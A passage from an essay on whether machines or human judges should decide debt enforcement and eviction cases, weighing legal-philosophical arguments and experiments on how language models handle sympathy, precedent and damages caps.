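| The firm makes a claim | £96 interest for one year at 8%, £80 court fee, £80 legal costs | £1,456 |
| The court enters a default judgment | £22 legal costs | £1,478 |
| The firm moves the case to the High Court | About £130 in fees and costs | £1,608 |
| The agent sends a letter | £75 | £1,683 |
| The agent visits | £190, plus 7.5% of the amount over £1,000 | £1,918.60 |
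| Carol agrees to pay in instalments, then misses one | £495 | £2,413.60 |
| The agent takes her van to be sold | £525, plus 7.5% of the amount over £1,000 | £2,984.20 |

The debt is now almost two and a half times the original bill, and every step was lawful and correctly calculated. Interest also continues at 8% a year once the case is in the High Court, and would add about £118 over twelve months.

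The van is a bigger problem than the fees. Under rules made in 2013, enforcement agents must leave a debtor the tools and vehicles she needs for work, but only up to a total value of £1,350. Carol's van is worth £3,000, so the agent can take it. If it sells for £2,000 at auction, she still owes £984.20 on what began as a disputed roofing bill. Without the van she can't get to her customers, so she loses the business that might have paid the debt.

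Some of this would frustrate her creditor too. The firm did the work, waited more than a year and may still not have its £1,200, since much of the money from the van goes on enforcement costs. It might have done better with £60 a month, but nobody in the process had to ask Carol what she could afford unless she raised it herself.

If Carol owns her home, the firm can also apply for a charging order, which secures the debt on the property much like a mortgage. Court officials can deal with the application without a hearing if no one objects. To force a sale, though, the firm must apply separately to a judge, who can refuse and will consider anyone else who lives there. Ministers have set a £1,000 minimum for forcing a sale over a regulated credit debt, but it does not cover a roofing bill, and Carol owes more than that anyway.

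### Bankruptcy

Bankruptcy is more serious still. It cancels most of a person's debts, normally after a year, but a trustee first takes control of their assets and can sell their home. The trustee's fees also come out of those assets. A bankrupt person cannot run a company without a court's permission. In 2011 the ombudsman for English councils criticised the use of bankruptcy for unpaid council tax, because the costs could be many times the original debt.

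A creditor in England needs a debt of at least £5,000 to ask a court to make someone bankrupt. Until October 2015 the minimum was £750, so the roofing firm could then have threatened Carol with bankruptcy. The higher minimum prevents the firm from seeking her bankruptcy alone, but several creditors can combine their debts to reach £5,000.

Debtors applying for their own bankruptcy have not needed a judge since April 2016, when applications moved from the courts to an online system, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Guide to Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2025). An official now decides them. This seems reasonable because the debtor has asked for the order, often as the only way to stop creditors from pursuing them, even though the consequences are the same as when a creditor applies. Debtors may still misunderstand what bankruptcy will do to their home, so they need advice more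 than a hearing.

### Why a money limit is not enough

A legislature could let machines decide every debt claim below a threshold such as £1,500. The rule would be easy to apply and would cover most undefended English claims. Carol's £1,200 debt would qualify. But the amount that matters to her changes at every stage, and by the time the agent comes for the van, she owes almost £3,000.

Checking the running total against the limit would help only a little, because the limit is based on the size of the creditor's claim. How serious the decision is depends on what the next step would take from the debtor and whether a court could give it back. Carol works from the van, and a creditor could take it for £1,200 as easily as for £2,984.20. A £5,000 debt that someone repays from savings does far less harm.

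The check therefore has to be repeated before each serious step. A machine could enter the judgment against Carol if it had the contract and good evidence that the papers had reached her. It could also calculate her instalments and update the interest. A person should look at the case before an enforcement agent takes something she needs for work, a court orders the sale of her home, or a creditor makes her bankrupt. That person would need the power to refuse the step or impose smaller payments, because otherwise the check would only delay enforcement.

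Creditors will object that every extra check costs money and gives dishonest debtors time to hide their assets. A court can reduce the risk of hidden assets by freezing them while someone reviews the case. Reviewing cases just before enforcement, instead of reading every claim at the start, would keep the checks affordable because far fewer cases get that far. In 2025 there was one county court goods warrant for every eight default judgments. Reviewers would also spend their time on the debtors who stood to lose the most.

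## The case for a human judge and the case against

A person reviewing Carol's case before an agent took her van could see that she needs it for work and stop the sale. But a court could program software to do the same, and if the software was reliable, Carol might not care whether it or a person had saved her business. Lawyers and philosophers who want people to make such decisions therefore need reasons beyond the hope that a person will be kinder or more careful. Some of their reasons depend on judges making better decisions than machines, while others would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes.

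### Equity

The oldest argument for a human judge comes from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. Lawmakers have to write in general terms, and a general rule will sometimes fit a particular case badly because human affairs vary. Equity means correcting the rule in such a case to match what the lawmaker would have said if he had been present. Aristotle compared it to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of a stone.

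This describes Danielle Johnson's case well. Nobody who wrote the Universal Credit rules seems to have wanted a bank holiday to cost a school dinner lady £500 a year. It fits Maya's case less well, because Parliament must have known that some tenants would only just reach the arrears threshold. A judge who let her stay would be overruling the lawmakers, which goes beyond Aristotle's idea of equity.

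Aristotle was also wary of judges. In the *Rhetoric* he wanted laws to settle as much as possible in advance, because judges have to decide quickly and may let friendship, hatred or self-interest affect them. He described the equitable person as someone who takes less than the law allows, which in a rent case would mean the landlord.

Re and Solow-Niederman (2019) make a modern version of this argument in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*. They contrast "equitable justice", which relies on discretionary moral judgment, with "codified justice", which favours standard rules over discretion. They predict that AI will push courts towards codified justice, and that this change will encourage further use of AI. Because machines are cheap and look impartial, people may come to value consistency more and write more rules that suit machines. Those rules would make the next automated decision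 seem natural. Something like this happened in Johnson's case, when the Court of Appeal read the regulations more rigidly partly because a computer had to apply them.

But a language model can also adapt a rule to an individual case. Given an account of a tenant's lost job, it can explain why the rule's purpose doesn't fit her case. *Susskind* (Rose, 2026) reports that Richard Susskind, who has forecast the effects of technology on law for decades, thinks lawyers are wrong to expect the need for human judgement to protect them. On this view, equity is a reason to keep discretion in the law, but it does not settle who should exercise it. The prediction about codified justice is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the rules that governments will choose. A government that automates to save money may still prefer a fixed threshold, even if its software could apply a subtler rule.

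### Role reversal and mercy

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that a judge should be someone who could stand in the defendant's place. They say this gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule, since the people who apply the law also live under it. By their test, the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury. They count role reversal among the best reasons to keep juries, though they don't claim it explains how juries began.

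*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) argues that role reversal is a duty-based reason to keep some human judgment, even if machines become better in every practical respect. It also argues that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". Brennan-Marquez returned to the subject in a February 2026 lecture. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), justice concerns what people deserve, while mercy is by definition undeserved, so legal rules can never fully explain it.

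Both ideas fit a criminal trial better than an eviction. The judge who hears Tom's case has a secure salary and is unlikely to owe three months' rent. Their roles are reversible only in that the same housing law would apply to the judge. A jury of local people would probably include some tenants, but English possession cases don't have juries.

Mercy in a civil case also burdens the other party. A criminal court that spares an offender gives up the state's own claim to punish, but a judge who gives Tom five years to repay makes his landlord wait for the money. Because the landlord is entitled to a reason, the Housing Act has the judge decide whether eviction is reasonable. A tenant who shows that it isn't receives something closer to justice than to mercy.

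*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies directly to the original article. It accepts that role reversal is necessary for democratic government while humans do the judging, but treats it as a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve differently. One of those ends might be to stop a privileged group from imposing burdens it never has to bear. An AI judge has no privileges of its own to protect, but the government that buys it still has a financial interest in how it works. To address this, a court could have tenants help set the AI judge's standards and check its results.

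That would satisfy anyone who values role reversal for its effects, but not Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who think a person facing judgment is owed a judge who is equally exposed to the law.

### The last resort

Vos gave a different reason at Durham University in May 2025, calling judicial decisions "the end of the road" because nobody reviews the final court's decisions (Vos, 2025, *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*). Five months later, he told the legal technology conference Legal Geek that Parliament was unlikely to change the law just to reverse an ordinary machine ruling on injury damages (Vos, 2025, *What a difference a year makes*).

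However, a decision that nobody can correct should go to whoever makes the fewest mistakes. If that turned out to be a machine, finality would be a reason to use it. Vos himself raised another difficulty, that many people will ask why a machine shouldn't make the first decision if litigants can still appeal to a human judge. Letting a machine decide first would be safe for a tenant only if she could stay in her home until the appeal was over.

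Vos said in a February 2026 speech at the Old Bailey, *Justice for all, justice for the accused* (Vos, 2026), that people must have a fundamental right to have other humans determine final outcomes, at least unless they have accepted another method in advance. That exception needs limits, because a landlord could write the acceptance into every tenancy agreement, much as Dutch health insurers wrote e-Court into their policies, and most tenants would sign without noticing.

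Vos also argues from the human qualities of judges. He said at Durham that machines can't feel empathy or show mercy, and that they "cannot laugh or cry". He thinks people value the idiosyncratic qualities that make someone human. Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, took a similar view in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026. He wrote that judging can't be reduced to analytical logic, because "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important", according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He would let AI help judges navigate the documents in a complex fraud case, but never replace the judges.

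Vos values the idiosyncrasy of human judges, but it can look like bad luck to a tenant who gets a strict judge instead of a lenient one, as happened in Cook County.

Vos once said that people would never accept machines making emotional or empathetic decisions about their lives. At Durham he called that statement "perhaps too unequivocal", because others had persuaded him that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a child custody dispute.

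### Responsibility for a grave act

Evicting a family is a serious act, and arguably a person should have to look at the tenant, hear her answer, make the order and give reasons in public. Judges take an oath to do this without fear or favour, and Briggs considers their work a vocation with its own ethical rules. He contrasts them with the owners of the AI platforms, a small number of mainly American corporations that owe no loyalty to the UK and are "just there to make money".

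Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, raised a related worry in a lecture reported in Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence*. She warned that if courts design, buy and evaluate AI mainly to save time, managerial aims may override the judiciary's constitutional role.

A court could meet some of these concerns by running the software on its own computers and making a named official responsible for it. Judges are also less accountable than people who make this argument suggest. In England a tenant can't sue a judge for an honest mistake, and a judge who wrongly evicts someone will usually face nothing worse than having the decision overturned on appeal. When Ground 8 applies, the judge can even truthfully tell Maya that Parliament made the decision.

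But an official who is accountable for a system is accountable mainly for its overall record. A minister could defend the software by pointing out that it was right in 98 cases out of 100, but that would not help the two tenants whose cases it got wrong. A judge has to justify each eviction order to the person who will lose her home.

Even if a machine could accurately predict how a good judge would decide each case, its predictions would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a valid judgment has to rest on reasons of another kind. If he is right, a machine might produce an excellent explanation of why Tom must leave, although nobody had decided to evict him for those reasons.

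Human reasoning is not always much better in this respect. A judge may come to dislike a tenant within a minute and only afterwards find legal reasons for ruling against them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi compares the machine with a judge who decides for the reasons given, but nobody can confirm from a written judgment that its author did so.

### The chance to persuade

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that courts differ from other decision-makers in how people take part. Someone affected by a court's decision can present evidence and arguments for a result in her favour, and the court has to respond to them. A tenant can therefore try to change the mind of the person deciding her case.

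A machine could give Maya more opportunity to speak than a judge can. It could spend an hour asking her about the damp, late in the evening and in her first language, while the judge may have five minutes. If the purpose of a hearing is to bring out the facts and arguments, a machine might do that better.

A machine judge might also be too easy to persuade. Vos said at Durham that machines in experiments had given equally compelling reasons for opposite results in a wide range of cases. A landlord with 500 flats could try different wording in each claim and learn what worked, while most tenants would have only one attempt.

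Sumption's point about persuasion is that people who lose will not accept a decision from a machine as readily as from a human being. This matters because courts depend on most losers complying without force. But his claim is a prediction about public attitudes, which may change, and researchers can test it. Vos remembers a school debate about whether cameras could ever enforce speed limits. Most people thought the public would never accept such a restriction on liberty, but drivers now take the cameras for granted.

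### How the law grows

Vos's third reason at Legal Geek was that an AI decision reflects the state of intelligence at one moment, "without the application of developing human thought". He fears that people could eventually become unable to check a machine's rulings, and would then have little influence on future law. Judges in England have changed the law many times by deciding that an old rule no longer made sense. A system trained on their past decisions might keep applying the old rule.

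Developers release new models often, so models that stop improving may be less of a problem than what their successors learn from. If machines decided most cases, later machines would learn largely from the rulings of earlier ones. An early mistake about what counts as reasonable could then become the accepted view without any person having chosen it.

The argument is strong for appeal courts and fairly weak for a routine possession hearing. A county court ruling on Tom's arrears doesn't bind any other court, and few such rulings appear in law reports. The law on tenants' homes developed through Supreme Court cases such as *Pinnock* and *McDonald*. A country could automate many first decisions and still leave the development of the law to people.

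But it would need enough people who could do the work. Briggs asks how well judges would develop or even maintain their skills if they mostly reviewed machine drafts. Lord Sales, deputy president of the Supreme Court, predicts that AI may lead to a smaller but better-trained "expert cadre" of lawyers and judges to supervise it. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports Lord Sales's proposal to train future lawyers without AI. Some of them would presumably have to learn by deciding ordinary cases, even if a machine could decide them faster.

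### Delay, cost and inconsistency

The case against human judges starts with delay. Vos told the Legal Geek audience that AI could assess injury damages in a couple of minutes, while the wait for a judge might be more like two years. Eviction is quicker, but in 2025 landlords in England and Wales typically waited about six months from starting a claim to recovering the property, according to Ministry of Justice figures. If a tenant paid none of her £1,000 monthly rent in that time, her landlord would lose another £6,000. A landlord with a mortgage might then risk repossession too.

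Delay can help a tenant who wants to stay, but it also lets her arrears grow until no repayment plan is realistic. Tenants bring claims too. If Maya sued for £600 over the damp in her flat, she might wait about a year for a small-claims trial, and many people in her position would give up or never sue.

Faster decisions would remove only part of this waiting. Much of the six months in a possession case comes after the order, while the landlord waits for bailiffs, and a machine that made orders in two minutes would lengthen that queue.

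Some lawyers now say they would prefer a machine judge for its own qualities. *I would rather be judged by a robot* (Downes, 2026) summarises an argument by Zoe McCallum that AI has a complete understanding of the law, is unaffected by the time of day, and is far less biased than people. Downes accepts much of this but thinks it overlooks people's ability to sense countless details that affect a decision, even if they can't name them. Downes also describes AI systems as "still toys in comparison" with a brain.

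That may well be true of a good judge, but prejudice can also work through impressions that nobody can put into words. A tenant can't appeal effectively against a feeling, so the law requires judges to give reasons. Those reasons have to justify the decision without relying on details the judge can't describe.

### The expected flood of claims

Briggs forecasts a "tsunami" of claims drafted with free AI tools, which would make delay a more urgent problem. Vos also expects a surge, because the cost and scarcity of lawyers used to limit the number of claims. He estimates that England and Wales have about 15 million disputes a year, large and small. The county courts received 1.94 million claims in 2025. If AI turned one in 20 of the other 13 million disputes into a claim, the county courts would receive about 650,000 more claims a year, an increase of about a third. This estimate is rough because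 some of those disputes would go to other courts or tribunals.

The record number of claims from April to June 2026 doesn't yet prove Briggs right. Car park companies probably account for much of the growth, and they were suing in bulk before chatbots could draft a claim.

AI could also add to the courts' work by helping defendants. Claimants won about 346,000 judgments by default in those three months, while defendants contested 82,000 claims. If a chatbot had helped one in ten of the defaulting defendants to file a defence, the courts would have had nearly 35,000 more contested cases, a rise of more than 40%. Many of those people would have had something worth saying, so part of any rise caused by AI would come from people using rights they already had on paper.

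Raising fees to reduce the number of cases is unlawful if people can no longer afford to go to court. Briggs cites *UNISON* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down employment tribunal fees for that reason. Judges also cannot solve the problem by working faster. Briggs reports that Brazilian judges make an average of nine decisions per working day, spending less than an hour on each, and the country still has a backlog of about 80 million cases.

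### Judging the result

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks we should judge a machine by the opinions it writes, not by how it reaches its decisions. In *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019), he proposed a contest. A program and ten average judges would each decide the same ten cases and write opinions. A panel of experts, perhaps retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing which were the program's. If the program's opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as those of the average judge, it would be good enough for the job.

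The comparison with an average judge matters because few tenants get the best one. Volokh compares the next step to a law firm making a junior lawyer a partner, after checking her drafts one by one until it trusts her judgment. A court could similarly let software decide cases once its draft opinions almost never needed changing. He adds that AI judges would probably have to explain every ruling, while human judges often issue one-line decisions and expect people to trust them.

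Volokh's test has gaps that matter in eviction. An opinion can be persuasive even if it relies on a rent account that wrongly includes a locksmith's bill. He accepts that fact-finding needs a separate test, using cases in which the truth is known, but his panel would still not notice a question that nobody had asked the tenant. The average can also hide how errors are distributed. A flaw in a program that every court used would harm similar tenants across the country, whereas a careless judge harms the people in one courtroom. Volokh regards hacking and exploiting glitches as the most serious practical dangers.

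People also disagree about what counts as an error. Volokh lists a judge's sympathy for litigants with moving but legally irrelevant life stories among the human prejudices that AI might avoid. A supporter of equity might see that sympathy as the reason to have a judge. Under housing law, whether a judge should act on it depends on the case. A judge would be breaking the law by sparing Maya because she had a sick child, but would be making a mistake by ignoring a sick child in Tom's case.

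### A right to a good machine

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago looked for a principle that would justify a general right to a human decision and didn't find one. He considered accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, and wider harm to society. He concluded that concerns about fair procedure, privacy and discrimination usually call for a right, enforceable in court, to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

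A system is calibrated when its predictions match what happens. If software gives each of 100 tenants a 70% chance of keeping to a repayment plan, about 70 should do so. A tenant with Huq's right could challenge software that consistently underestimated the chances of people like her, without having to show that a human would have been kinder.

Huq describes two American cases, one that supports relying on machines and one that supports human review. The city of Flint, Michigan, used machine learning to find defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, it let people choose where to dig instead, and they found defective pipes far less often. In the other case, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for housing assistance. She was refused help, and the error was discovered only when one conscientious official looked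 into it.

Calibration would be hard to measure in eviction cases. A court learns whether tenants keep to a repayment plan only if a judge lets them stay, so its records contain little evidence of how evicted tenants would have done. Even a perfect forecast would leave part of Tom's case undecided. Software might establish that he has a 70% chance of repaying the debt in five years, but no later event can show whether his landlord should have had to take that risk.

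Huq limited his argument to decisions that governments make in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as welfare and bail. He thought this excluded many civil and criminal trials. But he based the limit on what the technology could do in 2020. Language models can now deal with much less uniform cases, so on his reasoning the argument should extend to more kinds of decisions.

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of administrative law, makes a similar case for government agencies. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he argued that automated agencies could satisfy the long-standing principles of American administrative law, and might do so better than human officials. He worried that an automated state could be less empathic, and thought the law would have to prevent that. He also warned against exaggerating the empathy of existing bureaucracies, and the experience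 of the British carers who were afraid to telephone the DWP probably supports him. He is discussing agencies whose decisions a court can review, so he doesn't answer Vos's point about the court itself.

### If machines judged better

If machines eventually decide cases at least as well as the average judge, any argument that relies on judges reasoning more carefully or noticing more would fail. Equity would still be a reason to write discretion into the law, but a machine could exercise that discretion. The last-resort argument would hold only as a claim that people are entitled to have a human decide last, whatever the quality of the decision. The arguments from role reversal and personal responsibility would be unaffected, since neither depends on accuracy. The argument from public acceptance would apply for as long as the public was reluctant to accept machine judges.

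Following the remaining arguments for human judges could lead to more wrongful evictions. If judges wrongly evicted four in every 100 tenants who contest a case, and a machine wrongly evicted two, keeping the judges would mean that 200 more households wrongly lost their homes in every 10,000 contested cases. Few of those families would think it worth losing their home so that a person could take responsibility for the decision.

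The comparison assumes that each case has a right answer. That is true of how much rent Maya owes and whether her notice was valid, and a court that ignored a better machine on those questions would be harming tenants for the sake of a principle. It is less clearly true of whether evicting Tom is reasonable. Vos stressed at Durham that judges often have more than one acceptable answer to choose from, and in those cases a machine can be more consistent than a judge but not more correct. A judge could let software check the figures and look for missed defences, then make the remaining choice personally. Most of the 200 households would keep their homes, provided the judge took the software's findings seriously.

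The wait is easier to deal with, at least for eviction. At the spring 2026 rate, landlords bring nearly 95,000 possession claims a year. Giving each one half an hour with a judge would take about 47,000 hours, the full working time of some 30 judges. Reading the papers and giving reasons might double that. A government could pay for 60 judges, and it could free up some existing judges for the work by letting machines decide small disputes in which nobody's home or livelihood is at risk.

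The arguments for a human judge seem strong enough in Tom's case to justify the expense. The law allows a real choice about his home, either answer might be acceptable, and a person should have to make that choice and explain it to him. The arguments are much weaker in Maya's case while Ground 8 stays as it is. Hearing the result from a person has some value, but she would probably give that up for a lower chance of a wrongful eviction.

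## Testing how AI weighs hardship and whether people accept its decisions

Keeping Tom's case for a human judge costs money, which is easier to justify if AI models are bad at weighing hardship. Researchers have begun to test whether they are by giving models and people the same case files and changing one detail at a time. Their main experiments used a war-crimes appeal, a car accident and a series of short invented disputes. None of these was an eviction, so applying the results to Tom's case requires care.

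### A war-crimes appeal

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn asked 31 US federal judges to decide an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supported an army that attacked civilians, and was convicted of aiding its crimes. He appealed, arguing that he had never directed his help specifically at those crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn gave some judges an earlier ruling on the same legal question (a precedent) that supported the conviction, and gave others one that supported overturning it. They also varied the defendant, who either deeply regretted the violence and later helped to run a reconciliation commission, or publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character should have made little difference, because regretting a crime afterwards doesn't make someone innocent of it.

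Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. They ran each of the four versions 25 times and compared the results with those of the judges and of 91 law students. These are the shares of decisions that upheld the conviction, calculated from the differences they report:

| Version of the case | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent supports the conviction | 98% | 65% | 92% |
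| Precedent supports overturning it | 76% | 86% | 60% |
| Sympathetic defendant | 90% | 56% | 77% |
| Unsympathetic defendant | 84% | 93% | 77% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant. GPT-4o was slightly harder on the sympathetic one, but the difference could easily be chance. The model did respond to precedent, but it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent favoured overturning them. The students followed precedent more closely.

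The judges upheld the conviction more often when the earlier ruling favoured the defendant, which is odd. This may be chance, since there were so few judges, and the precedents did not bind them. But it makes their decisions hard to use as an example of wise discretion.

Posner and Saran lean towards thinking that GPT-4o was the worse judge, because it decided like a student and few people would want students as judges. This resemblance is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the students' inexperience doesn't make their answer wrong. The judges' answer would be better only if they had a good reason for it, and they never mentioned sympathy in their written explanations.

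In Tom's case hardship is legally relevant, and a model that ignores an irrelevant fact may still give proper weight to a relevant one.

Posner and Saran got a result more worrying for Tom when they told GPT-4o to consider how sympathetic the defendant was. Its explanations now often mentioned the defendant's later work for reconciliation, but his character still had no measurable effect on the outcome. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges look beyond the formal rules to morality and policy, it upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time and used moral arguments to defend the rule. An AI ruling that mentions Tom's sick child would therefore not prove that the child had affected the decision. However, Posner and Saran had told GPT-4o only that real judges often consider sympathy, not that the law required it.

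Posner and Saran reran the appeal on several other models, with mixed results. Sympathy had some effect in half of the tests in which a model could read the complete file, but in one of these, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the sympathetic defendant did worse. The newer Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the defendant's character because it had to work from summaries of the longest documents. That seems unlikely, because the details about him were in the agreed facts and both sides' arguments, which GPT-4o received in full.

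GPT-4o was also inconsistent. When Posner and Saran later repeated their 100 runs with the same settings, 24 gave a different result. A court could hardly promise Tom equal treatment if running the program again might save his home. The court could run each case many times and use the majority result, and a close split might be a sign that a person should decide.

### A car accident and a harsh limit

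GPT-5 earned its perfect score, in the comparison with 61 federal judges, on a more ordinary case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had invented for an earlier study. In it, Beatrice Parker was badly hurt in a car that her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. She would receive all of it under Nebraska law but only $250,000 under Kansas law, which caps such damages. The accident happened in one of those states, and both friends lived in the other.

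The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some imagined sitting in Wyoming, where a fixed rule required them to use the law of the place where the accident happened. The others imagined sitting in South Dakota, where they had to find the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann considered this to be the state where both friends lived. The researchers also made either Parker or the driver more sympathetic by varying details such as whether someone worked as a paramedic or dealt drugs.

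This time sympathy had no clear effect on the judges and none on GPT-5. Human judges therefore can't be relied on to favour the more sympathetic party, though the war-crimes appeal suggests that they sometimes do.

The judges' score of 52% may be too low. Under the Wyoming rule, 10 out of 13 gave the correct answer. Under the South Dakota test only 22 out of 48 did, but Posner and Saran doubt that the test has a single correct answer, because it lists several factors and allows exceptions. However, 14 of the 26 South Dakota judges who gave the "wrong" answer thought the friends lived in different states. They overlooked that what matters legally is where people lived at the time of the accident, which is a mistake even if the test allows discretion. If the other 12 were using legitimate discretion, the judges' score would rise to 72%, still well below GPT-5's.

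The finding about the cap is the most relevant to eviction. Like the three-month threshold for rent arrears, the cap gives the same result however badly it fits the person before the court. Only 31% of the judges applied Kansas law, although 46% should have, and two Wyoming judges openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid it. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but the judges may have been softening a rule they thought unjust.

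GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama 4 models also tended to avoid the cap, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro applied it every time the law required. If newer models continue in this direction, replacing judges would remove a kind of leniency that no statute mentions. A judge who felt sorry for Maya, for example, might be more willing to accept that the damp in her flat justified some compensation, which would bring her debt below the threshold. Her landlord could fairly complain about that, but Maya would lose that chance if an AI decided her case.

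### Following the law or doing justice

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) report six experiments on a conflict between rules and fairness. They collected about 50,000 decisions on short written cases from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, members of the public and legal professionals, including judges.

The people balanced the legal rules against justice, but the models did not. They largely ignored justice when Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide on the basis of justice. Having to give reasons or seeing precedents influenced people but made little difference to the models' answers. The models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what a judge would do, but they remained far more rigid than people.

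Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) found something similar in *Human Realignment* when they asked models for advice on moral dilemmas. OpenAI's o3-mini based its decisions on moral duties when they told it to, but it did not balance those duties against the consequences.

If court software behaved like this, whoever wrote its instructions would have great power over evictions. Adding or deleting one sentence about fairness might determine whether thousands of tenants keep their homes. But the experiments used cases where law and justice conflict, which describes Maya's position better than Tom's. They don't show how well a model would weigh hardship when the law requires it to. An experiment would have to test that separately, using legally relevant facts.

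### When the other party cannot pay

Some experiments on contracts come closer to a debt case. Katz reports on his research page, *AI and the Law*, that people sometimes waive their contractual rights, and even share a loss, when the other party faces genuine hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

People are also more lenient in some cases than in others. Katz and Feldman, in *The Promise and Perils of Empathy in Contracts*, found that people's willingness to overlook a broken contract depended partly on whether an individual or a company had broken it and how formally the parties had negotiated it. A tenant might therefore get more sympathy than a firm that owed the same rent.

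A model's tendency not to forgive could affect tenants long before a hearing. If Maya's landlord or Carol's roofer used software that behaved like GPT-4o to decide whether to accept instalments, the answer might always be no. A rule reserving court decisions for human judges would not prevent this.

Research on debt inside the courts has so far looked at using AI to help people decide. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, is about AI that helps the people who check default judgments.

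### Newer models and real cases

GPT-4o was more than two years old by late 2026, and later models have done better at taking circumstances into account. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries and tested models on half of them. The models received the evidence, the statutes and comparable past cases, and had to choose the charge, the outcome and the sentence.

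Lawyers wrote three judgments for each case. One gave the court's actual decision, one applied the statute rigidly whatever the circumstances, and one relied on unsupported legal grounds. The researchers then worked out which of the three outcomes the model's answer was closest to. These are the results for the four commercial models:

| Model | Closest to the court's decision | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
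|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |

Courts usually have to consider an offender's circumstances when choosing a sentence, so this is a better guide to Tom's case than the war-crimes appeal. GPT-5.6 gave exactly the same sentence as the court 85% of the time. The models were still too rigid in 39 of their 53 misses, but they missed much less often than one would expect from the earlier experiments.

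The test was easier than a real case in some ways. An answer only had to be closer to the court's decision than to two deliberately bad ones. The researchers had also already gathered the relevant law and background, whereas Tom might bring only a rent statement and a letter from his doctor. Agreement with past decisions also has limited value if those decisions were too harsh, since a model that copied them would still score well.

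*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models, including two versions of ChatGPT 5, for the "virtuous victim" effect, a tendency to think better of someone's character because another person has wronged them. The effect was larger in the models than in people. In a possession case, it could help either side, because a tenant whose landlord ignored a leak and a landlord owed months of rent can both look like victims.

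Tests of sentencing have also favoured the models, although the measure is open to question. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as its benchmark, and every model came closer to it than the judges did. A system that gives middling answers will do well on such a test. Suppose three judges would give Tom 12, 24 and 60 months to clear his arrears. The average of 32 months isn't necessarily the best answer, because the judge who chose 60 may have noticed something the others missed.

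In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested whether models can predict what ordinary people consider reasonable. Across more than 10,000 simulated judgments, some models used the same factors as people but often weighted them differently. This is a serious limitation in eviction cases such as Tom's, where almost anyone could list the facts that matter and the judge's main task is to decide how much each should count.

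The choice of model may matter more than the choice of judge. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* asked five AI systems whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if they could fully compensate the other party. In the basic version, GPT-5 advised breaking it 100% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The gap between strict and lenient eviction judges in Cook County was about 7 percentage points. These figures measure different things, but a court that bought one model for all its courtrooms would be making a large decision about its tenants, possibly without realising it.

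### How to test a machine on evictions

Katz proposes evaluating AI's discretionary decisions for accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness. In eviction cases, sensitivity to the right facts is probably the most important of these, and a lack of it could easily go unnoticed in a court's overall figures.

Suppose a court tries two systems on 100 tenants who owe the same amount of rent. Half fell behind because of illness and are now back at work, and the other half stopped paying without explanation. The first system lets 35 tenants in each group stay. The second lets 45 of those who were ill stay, and 25 of the others. Both systems evict 30 tenants, but only the second system's decisions depend on why the tenants fell behind.

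Researchers could test how an AI weighs hardship by giving it pairs of files that are identical except for one fact. The result should sometimes change if that fact is relevant under housing law, such as a new job, but never if it is irrelevant, such as the tenant's name. Housing judges could decide the same files separately to show how much they agree. If they split evenly on a file, researchers couldn't mark the AI's answer right or wrong and would have to assess whether its reasons were sound.

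The test files would need to be as untidy as real ones. In the experiments so far, the model was given the sympathetic facts and only had to decide what to do with them. Tom might not mention his illness unless someone asked, so a fair test would include the questioning as well as the decision. The test should also be repeated for each new model, given how differently GPT-4o and GPT-5 handled the damages cap.

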